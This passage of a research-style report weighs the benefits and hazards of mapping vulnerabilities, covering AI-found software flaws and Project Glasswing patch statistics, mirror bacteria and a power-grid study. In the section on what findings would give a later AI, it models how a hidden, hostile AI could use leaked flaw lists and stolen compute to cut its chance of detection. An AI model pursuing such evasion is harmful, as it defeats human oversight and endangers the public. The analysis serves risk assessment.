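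In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concluded that governments should improve their defences and stop trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors, which he called "an unwinnable battle". He described a careless young hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with two commercial models that were no longer the best available. The hacker gave only vague instructions, and one of the models did most of the technical work. Uren thinks that a free model could now do the same. This means that many more people can look for flaws, but it doesn't show that unskilled people can find the ones that Mythos finds.

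A lead of six months would still be valuable to a thief, who could steal the list of software flaws on the first day and have six months to use it. The lead is short enough to make searching for these flaws look sensible, since other people will soon find many of them anyway.

### Weaknesses outside software

Outside software there are no databases of duplicate reports, so the evidence comes from a few unusual cases. The most deliberate test was the Nth Country Experiment, which the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could design an atomic bomb without access to secrets. It hired three physicists who had just finished school and had no knowledge of weapons, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*.

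The physicists used only unclassified sources. In three years they produced a design for what the laboratory considered a "credible nuclear weapon", according to the National Security Archive. If all three worked on it throughout, the design took about nine person-years, a tiny fraction of the work the Manhattan Project had needed.

The experiment suggests that keeping a design secret gives only a few years of protection against capable people who know what they are looking for. But the physicists already knew the most important fact, that a bomb works. They had been told where to look, much like the models in HoF-Bench. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can work out the details of a dangerous idea, but not how soon they would have had the idea on their own.

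Building a nuclear bomb takes fissile material as well as a design, and the scarcity of that material did far more than secrecy to keep the number of nuclear states low. If bombs were easy to make, as Bostrom imagines, not knowing how would be almost the only obstacle. If defenders discovered the method and it leaked, attackers would have nearly everything they needed.

By contrast, the search for pandemic viruses suggests that others might not find the same weaknesses. By Esvelt's account, even well-funded scientists had failed to find a credible threat. This case differs because nobody can confirm such a threat by reading and thinking.

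Other parts of biology are more like software. The exercise with toxic molecules and the Paraphrase Project both needed only computers, and skilled people could repeat such work within hours. Others are likely to find a weakness soon if they can discover and check it cheaply with widely available tools. If each check takes months in a specialised laboratory, the weakness may stay hidden for a long time, and there is a stronger case for not looking for it.

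This could change as AI gets better at predicting the results of experiments. Nobody knows how much laboratory work AI will be able to skip, so estimates of rediscovery in biology could go out of date as suddenly as the 2017 estimates for software did.

### What findings would give a later AI

How much the defenders' findings would help a later AI depends on what they would save it, most obviously time. Suppose the mapping AI needed six months in a large data centre. An equally skilled later AI with a tenth of the computing power would need five years to repeat the search, while one with ten times the computing power would need less than three weeks.

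An AI trying to stay hidden is more likely to be in the first situation. It could use only the computing power it could rent or steal unnoticed, and its makers might find it and shut it down long before the five years were up. A copy of the findings would remove that delay.

Findings could also lower a later AI's risk of detection by reducing the number of experiments it has to run. To test whether an attack works, an AI may have to probe somebody's network, order unusual materials or persuade a laboratory to run a test. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible lines of attack, a list of dead ends cut the average number of attempts from 91 to about nine. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of detection, that cuts the overall chance of detection from 60 per cent to about 9 per cent. With a perfect ranking, the AI would need only one attempt, and the risk would be 1 per cent.

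This matters much more in biology than in software. An attacker can copy a public program onto a private computer and attack it a million times without anyone knowing. An attacker can also secretly test any other weakness that an AI can study entirely by simulation.

A later AI that is bad at finding weaknesses has the most to gain from earlier findings, because they could lead it to attacks it would never have discovered. HoF-Bench gives some idea of how much a hint can help, since the smallest model it tested, GPT-OSS 20B, found 40 of the 95 flaws when given the files to examine. Checking a suggestion is often much easier than coming up with it, so a mediocre AI with a good map of weaknesses could be nearly as dangerous as a more capable one that has to search for them itself.

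A later AI that searches as well as the mapping AI did, and has plenty of computing power, would gain little from leaked findings because it would soon discover most of them itself. If defenders have repaired the weaknesses, many of its best attacks would also no longer work. The search is therefore most useful against a strong later AI, while a leak does the most harm if it reaches a weak one.

Defenders will probably face weaker AIs first. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, findings about software weaknesses will help a weaker AI for perhaps a year before ordinary progress makes them redundant. Findings that took years of laboratory work could stay useful for much longer, so defenders would have to protect them for longer.

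## Are software flaws repaired faster than attackers can use them?

If other people's AI will be able to find most of today's software flaws within a year or so, searching for them now helps only if defenders can fix them in that time. The best evidence on whether they can comes from Project Glasswing, the largest AI mapping effort on public record. Anthropic publishes figures for part of it.

### From a finding to an installed patch

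Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

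Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. In August, it added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as searching for flaws, but the volunteers who have to check those patches are usually short of time rather than credits.

The partners search their own software and publish little about what they find. Anthropic searches open-source software itself and keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The model first flags a possible flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and, if it is real, writes a report for the program's maintainers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, which Anthropic sends them directly. The maintainers then write, test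 and release a fix, and everyone who uses the program has to install the new version.

At first, very few findings led to a patch. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

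Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, some had probably released patches without announcing them, and many had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

If the first reason were the main one, most of the patches should have arrived by the autumn. The dashboard's totals for all severities allow a rough check. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded the numbers of reports and patches in May.

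| Findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, so waiting helped. But between these dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and some of the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an independent check won't describe real flaws. Even so, patching could take too long if attackers will have equally good models in a year.

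Many findings never reach the maintainers. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were repeats or flaws that the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity. These are the worst entries on a map, since the finder knows that the flaw is real and the people who could repair it don't know about it.

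Companies that repair their own code can be much faster, because they don't have to report a flaw to outsiders and wait for a volunteer to read the report. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's security product, which used a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

### What the disputed counts measure

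In November, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity compared Anthropic's 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, or one fix for every 175 findings, and wrote that this "looks like a staggering failure to me". He added that the totals had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

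People on both sides of this argument use numbers that count different things:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least 129,000 | Verified flaws that partners found from April to July |
| 37,966 | Candidates that Anthropic's models found in open-source software, most of them unchecked |
| 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers |
| 629 | Reported findings that maintainers have patched |
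| 442 | Flaws in the international CVE catalogue that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic |
| 217 | Entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed |

The ledger is a separate list on which Anthropic publishes a hash commitment for each finding it has reported or plans to report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a small German website, compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that VulnCheck had used the lower of two official counts of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger lists 4,866 findings as disclosed to maintainers but not fixed. Together with the 217 listed as fixed, these nearly equal the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The two counts of repairs therefore probably differ because about 400 findings that the ledger lists as merely disclosed have patches.

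The claim of 15 new fixes has the same problem. VulnCheck itself noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches. By November it showed 629, so maintainers had patched about 208 more flaws. Dividing the number of fixes by 37,966 is also unfair, because maintainers can't patch flaws that nobody has reported to them. A better measure of their work is the share of reports with a patch, which is still low at 12 per cent.

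Garrity also pointed out that more than 1,600 ledger entries had become duplicates since September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so these entries are not evidence of rediscovery, although Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. They do suggest that the 37,966 candidates include many repeats, since they make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries.

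He has better grounds for doubting that 94.2 per cent of the findings are real. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total. It also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, so a "real" finding may give the maintainer nothing useful to do.

Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, has had a worse experience. According to Poireault, Anthropic sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine. Curl has been checked so much already that it may have few serious flaws left, but Stenberg still had to read the reports.

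Projects overloaded with reports can also end up making flaws public. KIberblick says that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because it was getting so many reports from all sources. Anyone can now read about these flaws before curl repairs them. Although they are supposed to be less serious, a finder may misjudge a flaw's severity, and an attacker may be able to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

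Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, KIberblick's publisher runs its own AI scanner, and Anthropic sells the model. The dispute also concerns only a small part of the project, Anthropic's open-source work. According to The Hacker News, that work had uncovered about 5,500 verified flaws by October. The partners found another 129,000, so the open-source work accounts for only 4 per cent of the verified total. More than 33,000 of the flaws in that total were serious. The totals came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. It has not said how many of these flaws the partners have repaired, which matters far more than how many they found.

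Finally, Garrity argues that the flaws can't be very dangerous, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. But that number would also be low if the flaws were dangerous and defenders repaired them in time. Nor is it clearly lower than usual. For most software makers, attackers exploit about 1 per cent of flaws within 90 days of publication, which would be four or five out of 442. Some of the 442 have been public for less than 90 days, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

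### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Public records of disclosed flaws show part of what the partners did. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these records to compare 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. The 13 firms were the launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms had other AI tools, so the comparison measures the effect of having a better model rather than of having AI at all.

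Mosk compared the number of flaws each firm disclosed in the six months before and after the launch. Before the launch, the firms with access each disclosed about 29 a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120 per cent, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase wasn't limited to trivial flaws.

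The size of the effect depends on the comparison. When Mosk used 26 large firms outside China instead, the rise was only about 40 per cent. He ended that comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined the project in June, so it covers only two months of access, and the effect was still growing.

The extra flaws seem to be new discoveries. Each firm's own staff found about four a month before the launch and 32 a month after it. If the firms had been clearing out old reports, the number of flaws that had waited a long time for publication would have risen, but it didn't change.

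Mosk also found no sign that repairs had slowed. He studied flaws that an outside programme, the Zero Day Initiative, had reported to software makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. But he could study only flaws that the makers had repaired and disclosed. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month. The firms may have a large backlog that outsiders cannot see.

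He then looked at records of attacks. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4 per cent before the launch, a drop of about two-thirds. But the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, so the smaller share does not necessarily mean that defenders were getting ahead.

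The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit fell because firms disclosed more flaws. Thirteen firms that each disclose 29 flaws a month disclose 377 in total, and the 6.5 that attackers exploit are about 1.7 per cent of that. If the firms disclose twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves, even though nobody has prevented an attack.

The effect is especially strong for zero-days, which attackers are already using when the maker discloses them. Companies often learn of a zero-day because they notice an attack. Flaws that an AI finds by reading code are usually discovered without an attack, so adding thousands of them to the records makes zero-days a smaller share of the total, whatever attackers are doing.

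If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall. Mosk found no significant change, but it was early to look for one, since most of the exploits attackers used in these months probably predated the launch. Even a real halving would be hard to distinguish from luck, because the firms had about four zero-days a month. They could expect eight in the two months this comparison covers, and if nothing had changed, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer.

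For all flaws exploited within three months, Mosk's margin of error ranges from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly two-fifths. His results therefore don't show whether Glasswing prevented attacks.

The data are more useful as evidence about the opposite worry, that publishing so many flaws would help attackers. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, yet there was no sign that attackers used the extra flaws. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the flaws most worth exploiting.

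AI could remove that limit. The comparison of numbers covers flaws disclosed in April and May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so most attackers probably had much weaker models than the partners did. Repeating the comparison a year later might give a different result.

The records also omit the attacks that matter most for a catastrophe. They show when exploitation became publicly known, so they miss undetected spying and exploits that governments save for a war. They count every exploited flaw equally, regardless of how much damage attackers did with it.

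Finally, attackers may have moved to easier targets, as outside researchers did. Researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software outside China. The researchers' move probably helped companies without Mythos, but criminals who did the same would harm them.

### When finding outruns repair

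Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, offers a simple model of what happens when AI speeds up the search but not the repairs. Software contains a pool of hidden flaws, which grows as programmers write new code. Searchers find some share of the pool each month, and those flaws join a queue. The repair team can clear only so many a month. The queue starts to grow if AI multiplies the speed of the search by more than

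k = μ / (θ × λ × U)

where μ is the number of repairs the team can make each month, θ is the share of findings that need repair, λ is the share of hidden flaws that people find each month without AI, and U is the number of hidden flaws.

Suppose a company's software has 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month its staff find 1 per cent of them, or ten, all of which need repair, and programmers add ten new ones, so the number of hidden flaws stays the same. The repair team can fix 20 a month, so the critical speed-up is 20 / 10, or 2. An AI that doubles the speed of the search keeps the team fully occupied, and a faster one creates a backlog.

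Now suppose the company gets an AI that searches ten times as fast. It finds 100 flaws in the first month and the team repairs 20, leaving 80 in the queue. The AI finds fewer each month as the pool shrinks, but the queue keeps growing for 21 months, reaching about 590 flaws. The team then needs almost six more years to clear it.

A more cautious company could slow its AI down so that it found exactly 20 flaws a month. After 21 months, the two companies would compare as follows:

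| | Fast search | Search at the pace of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired | 420 | 420 |
| Hidden flaws left | About 200 | 790 |
| Known but unrepaired flaws | About 590 | 0 |

Both companies have repaired the same number of flaws and have the same number left. By searching faster, the first company has only added about 590 unrepaired flaws to a list that someone could steal.

The list does let the company repair the worst flaws first, so its 420 repairs could prevent far more harm than 420 made in the order the flaws were found. But the company must know which flaws are worst, and Faghani expects overloaded teams to judge this badly. KIberblick reports an analysis of Glasswing's findings in which maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as high or critical, while Claude gave those ratings to 91.5 per cent, which is little help in deciding what to repair first.

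A fast search also makes more sense if attackers will soon find the hidden flaws anyway. The choice therefore depends on how well the company can rank its flaws and protect the list, and on how soon attackers will find the same flaws.

In the long run, the speed of the search stops mattering, because even a very fast AI can't keep finding more flaws than programmers create. In the example, programmers create ten a month, which is fewer than the team can repair, so the queue eventually disappears. If AI helped programmers write so much code that they created 25 flaws a month, the queue would keep growing. The company would then have to write safer code or hire more people to make repairs.

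Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected computer systems. According to the paper's summary, segmenting a network can work better than faster repairs when a few systems connect to many others. But in the results for such a network, faster repairs worked better. Doubling repair capacity reduced Faghani's measure of risk to 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60 per cent left it at 0.83. Doing both reduced it to 0.62. All the numbers in the simulation are invented, so the results are weak evidence about real networks, but they give no reason to neglect repairs.

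Open-source maintainers seem to be well past the critical speed-up. They receive more than six reports from Anthropic for every flaw they patch, and other people also send them reports. Anthropic has responded partly by holding findings back, which protects the maintainers but leaves Anthropic with a backlog of unreported flaws. It could instead find fewer flaws in projects that can't keep up, or pay people to help repair the flaws it finds.

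### How a patch helps attackers

Repairing a flaw creates a danger, because attackers can study the fix, work out what the flaw was and use it against people who haven't updated. Suppose a company sends a locksmith to replace a faulty back-door lock in each of its 100 identical office blocks. A burglar who watches him work on the first building learns which door to try at the other 99.

In Mosk's data, attackers are known to have exploited 221 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026. The attacks were known by the day of disclosure in 57 per cent of these cases, and the first evidence came later in the other 43 per cent. Some attackers in the later cases had probably already been using the flaw in secret, but others must have learned of it from the disclosure or the patch.

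AI makes this danger worse by helping attackers write exploits faster. In Faghani's model, users are exposed for the time the repair takes minus the time attackers need to write a working exploit. If users take 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes attackers ten times as fast, they need only 2 days, and users are exposed for 28 days.

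Some patches take far longer than 30 days to reach everyone. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software on billions of devices. The flaw would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have repaired wolfSSL and anyone can study the repair, but each device stays vulnerable until its maker includes the new version in an update and its owner installs it.

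Companies could install patches faster, and Anthropic advises them to do so by spending less time on testing. Its shorter disclosure windows will add to the pressure from January 2027. But companies test patches because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update wasn't a patch for a flaw, but it shows the risk of sending a change to all customers at once.

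Software makers can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a few users first, but this gives attackers more time to study it before everyone else is protected. AI can write patches quickly, but The Hacker News cites work by two security companies suggesting that such patches can introduce new flaws. A hurried patch may therefore cause a failure that affects every user, even when nobody was exploiting the original flaw.

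Taking a few days to test a patch is probably worth the delay for most flaws, since attackers exploit only 1 or 2 per cent of them. The delay is harder to justify if an attack has already begun or a single exploit could cause a catastrophe. Until a patch is installed, defenders can protect themselves in other ways, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or disconnecting systems that don't need to be online.

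The evidence supports searching hard for software flaws where the owner of the code can repair them within weeks, as Mozilla did. Where a few volunteers have to make the repairs, it supports a slower search or more money for repairs. The evidence is much less relevant to weaknesses in things like power stations and vaccines, because nobody can fix those the way a programmer fixes software, by testing a patch on a spare computer and copying it to a million others at almost no cost.

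## What to do about weaknesses that cannot be repaired quickly

Vaccines take longer to distribute than software patches because each dose has to be manufactured and given individually. A year after mass vaccination against Covid-19 began, more than two-fifths of the world's people had not received a dose. Large power transformers are also slow to replace, because manufacturers build them to order and they can weigh hundreds of tonnes. For an ecosystem such as a rainforest, no equivalent of a vaccine exists.

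The slower the repair, the longer a finding stays dangerous. Suppose a finding has a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year. If the repair takes two weeks, the chance of a leak in that time is less than 0.1 per cent. If it takes ten years, the chance is 18 per cent, and if there is no repair at all, the finding will almost certainly leak eventually. This is a reason for defenders not to look for weaknesses they can't repair, but finding one may still make the world safer, as it probably did when biologists came across one a few years ago.

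### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and proteins made of left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. None exists, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. James Smith, who directs a non-profit called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that this would be like moving a country's traffic to the other side of the road one car at a time. But people could eventually build one in a laboratory, and most specialists think they could do so in 10 to 30 years.

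A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because living things recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Smith compares the body's sensors to right-handed gloves, which don't fit a left hand. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect a mirror one, and many creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have less food, since many of the nutrients in nature also have the wrong handedness, but some are symmetrical and it could live on those.

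Slow growth would not make mirror bacteria safe. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and predators eat half of them each day, so their number stays the same. If mirror bacteria divided only once every ten days but nothing ate them, they would multiply about a thousandfold in 100 days and a millionfold in 200, unless they ran short of food first.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They considered drugs, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. These might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across all the soils, oceans and forests where the bacteria might live. Engineering the bacteria to survive only in a laboratory wouldn't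 help for long, because somebody else could remove the safeguard. Smith thinks that protective equipment and other general defences might save enough people and crops for humanity to survive, though avoiding the problem altogether would be much better.

### How the builders changed their minds

Some of the people who raised the alarm about mirror bacteria had earlier wanted to build them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria, which might teach them how cells work and might also make long-lasting drugs. The biologist John Glass, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was in the room. According to *The Doomsday Organism*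 (Zadeh), a team that included Kate Adamala then won grants of around $4 million to work towards a mirror cell. Funders in China and Europe supported similar work.

A few people had seen the danger earlier. Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed it out in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, but nobody pursued it because mirror life seemed too remote. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Esvelt to study biological risks, including this one. In February 2022, Esvelt described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope. Relman told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person".

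By late 2023, the consultations had become an organised attempt to prove the worry wrong. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought antibodies could deal with a mirror germ as they deal with any other shape. He changed his mind when he worked through the earlier steps that trigger antibody production, since several of them depend on handedness. Glass began to feel ill as he went through the arguments, because he had spent much of the previous 20 years developing techniques that someone could use to build a mirror cell.

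People who agree to spend months studying a possible catastrophe are probably more inclined than most to believe in it, so the group's failure to refute the idea is weaker evidence than it seems. But Adamala and Glass had strong professional reasons to find a mistake and didn't find one.

They had missed the danger for so long partly because each field knew only its own part of the facts. Chemists didn't realise how much progress biologists had made in building cells from scratch, biologists didn't realise how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and neither group had asked an immunologist. This accidental compartmentalisation hid the danger from the people creating it.

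### The decision to publish

The scientists kept the matter fairly private until late 2024. They briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass also told a committee of synthetic biologists under an embargo. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including two Nobel laureates, published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page analysis, the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*. They recommended that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

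The technical report on mirror bacteria acknowledges that publicity draws attention to a destructive possibility and is not always the best way to deal with a threat. It gives two reasons for accepting that hazard in this case. First, well-meaning scientists were likely to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected, and might make them hardier for convenience in the laboratory. Second, anyone with bad intentions would struggle to create them alone. Success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and specialised suppliers. If those people and suppliers know the danger, they can refuse to help, and they can keep the work difficult by not developing certain components.

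Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that, without a warning, well-meaning scientists have a 20 per cent chance of creating mirror bacteria within 30 years and malicious groups have a 1 per cent chance. If a warning cuts the scientists' chance to 2 per cent, it reduces the total risk unless it raises the malicious groups' chance to more than about 19 per cent. If no well-meaning scientist had been working towards mirror bacteria, the warning could not reduce the risk, and any help it gave malicious groups would increase it.

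The scientists could hardly have warned the right people in secret, because thousands of people, working in rival countries, might build, fund or supply a mirror cell. Like Szilard's colleagues, they would not give up a promising line of research without hearing why. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), adds that secrecy would be destabilising, because a country that sees its rival working in secret may suspect a weapon and start its own programme. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. A country that answered a rival's mirror bacteria with its own would only double the chance of an escape, so the promise makes sense here even though it would be strange for most weapons.

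The warning may still have given someone an idea. George Church, one of the 38, told *Harvard Magazine* that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. Smith now worries mainly about malicious groups and a hostile AI, since the scientists who once wanted to make mirror life have given it up. In 2025 he thought AI would speed up work on mirror life less than work on other biological threats, because the remaining steps need a lot of laboratory trial and error. That gives defenders more time, though they would lose much of it if AI could run laboratories.

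### Doubts about the danger

Not every biologist accepts the analysis. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild, because they would face fierce competition for food from organisms that have adapted to this world for billions of years. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, raises a medical objection in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, from BBC Science Focus. Short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and chemists could make mirror versions of the others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a worse problem than mirror bacteria.

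Perrin is at least partly right about drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that a few existing antibiotics should work and that scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines. But treating every species at risk would probably be impossible, and people might need the drugs continually if the soil and dust around them kept reinfecting them. A partial immune response may not be enough either. Smith notes that about 30 per cent of people born with a fault in one pathway that detects germs die before the age of two.

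Ellington's objection is harder to dismiss, because the case for a global catastrophe depends on the bacteria thriving outdoors. Researchers can test part of the objection without building anything dangerous. Exposing ordinary bacteria to mirror-image nutrients and chemicals should show the same thing as putting mirror bacteria into the natural world. Smith says the results so far are not reassuring, because the mirror-image chemicals harmed ordinary bacteria only at higher concentrations than usually occur in nature. Such tests can't show how a mirror bacterium would compete over years in a real forest.

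Others object to acting on a guess. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that this "doomsday scenario" distracts people from measurable threats. Ellington asks what else scientists might lose by giving up a line of work 25 years before it becomes dangerous. In this case they seem to lose little, because the useful products are individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. The 38 scientists want no new restrictions on most work with these molecules. WHO also thinks chemists could make enough of them without mirror bacteria.

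Restricting research does the most harm near the limit, where useful work may also bring the danger closer. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, has spent ten years working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It might make new drugs much easier to produce, but Glass thinks it would also bring mirror life much closer. Zhu replies that there is a wide gap between a molecular machine and a living cell. Nobody knows how wide, and the most direct way to find out would be to build a living mirror cell. Smith would rather stop too early, because an agreement may not hold once the techniques are ready. Scientists broadly agreed not to edit the genes of human embryos for pregnancy, but the techniques already existed, and one man who ignored the agreement used them in 2018.

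### Since the warning

The first results came quickly. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities said they would not fund such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing and that further progress could make it available to more people.

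Governments have done less. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't imposed a moratorium at once. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop, but Smith's organisation requested it, and the proceedings are not an official verdict on the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that a code of conduct and voluntary promises will lead to stronger government action.

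None of these steps is legally binding. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, thinks that funders and journals have the most power because scientists' careers depend on funding and publications. She admits that this works only for legitimate science. Smith also wants regulation of the technologies that lead towards mirror life. He is encouraged by a 1970s treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and others agreed not to alter the weather as a weapon, long before anyone could do it well.

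Detection might help enforce a ban. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way of detecting mirror life. But Kalra and colleagues warn that containment may be impossible once the first organism exists, so a detector might only confirm that prevention had failed.

### A study of the power grid

Electricity companies can protect their substations, but it takes years. In April 2013, attackers badly damaged a large substation in California. The substation's owner rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the transmission of electricity between American states, then used computer models to identify the substations whose loss would most harm the country. They concluded that losing a small number of the country's 55,000 substations at the same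 time, on a very hot day, could black out most of the United States.

The reporter Rebecca Smith revealed this conclusion in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2014. The newspaper gave the number of substations but did not name them. FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, called the article irresponsible and said it would help people who wanted to do harm. The Department of Energy's inspector general investigated and found that at least part of the study should have been classified from the start. He also criticised FERC's staff for sharing it without first determining how sensitive it was.

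The study mainly ranked substations by importance. Attackers already knew that substations existed, so the valuable secret was which ones mattered most. The article kept that secret but revealed that the list was short, which is an attention hazard. Nobody has since caused a national blackout, but so few people have both the means and the desire that this is weak evidence of how much the article helped them.

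On 7 March, five days before the article appeared, FERC ordered the industry to write compulsory rules on physical security, so the repairs that followed can't be credited to the article. The attack itself probably did more to bring them about. The same newspaper had described it at length in February, and several senators had then demanded binding rules. News of the attack was enough to start the work, without anyone publishing what the models had found.

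The rules took effect in October 2015. Each owner has to identify its own critical substations, have an outsider check the assessment and write a security plan. Owners keep the records on their own premises, so the rules don't create a complete list for someone to steal. The drawback is that an owner who looks only at its own sites can't see the danger that had worried FERC's staff, which was losing several sites at once, possibly with different owners.

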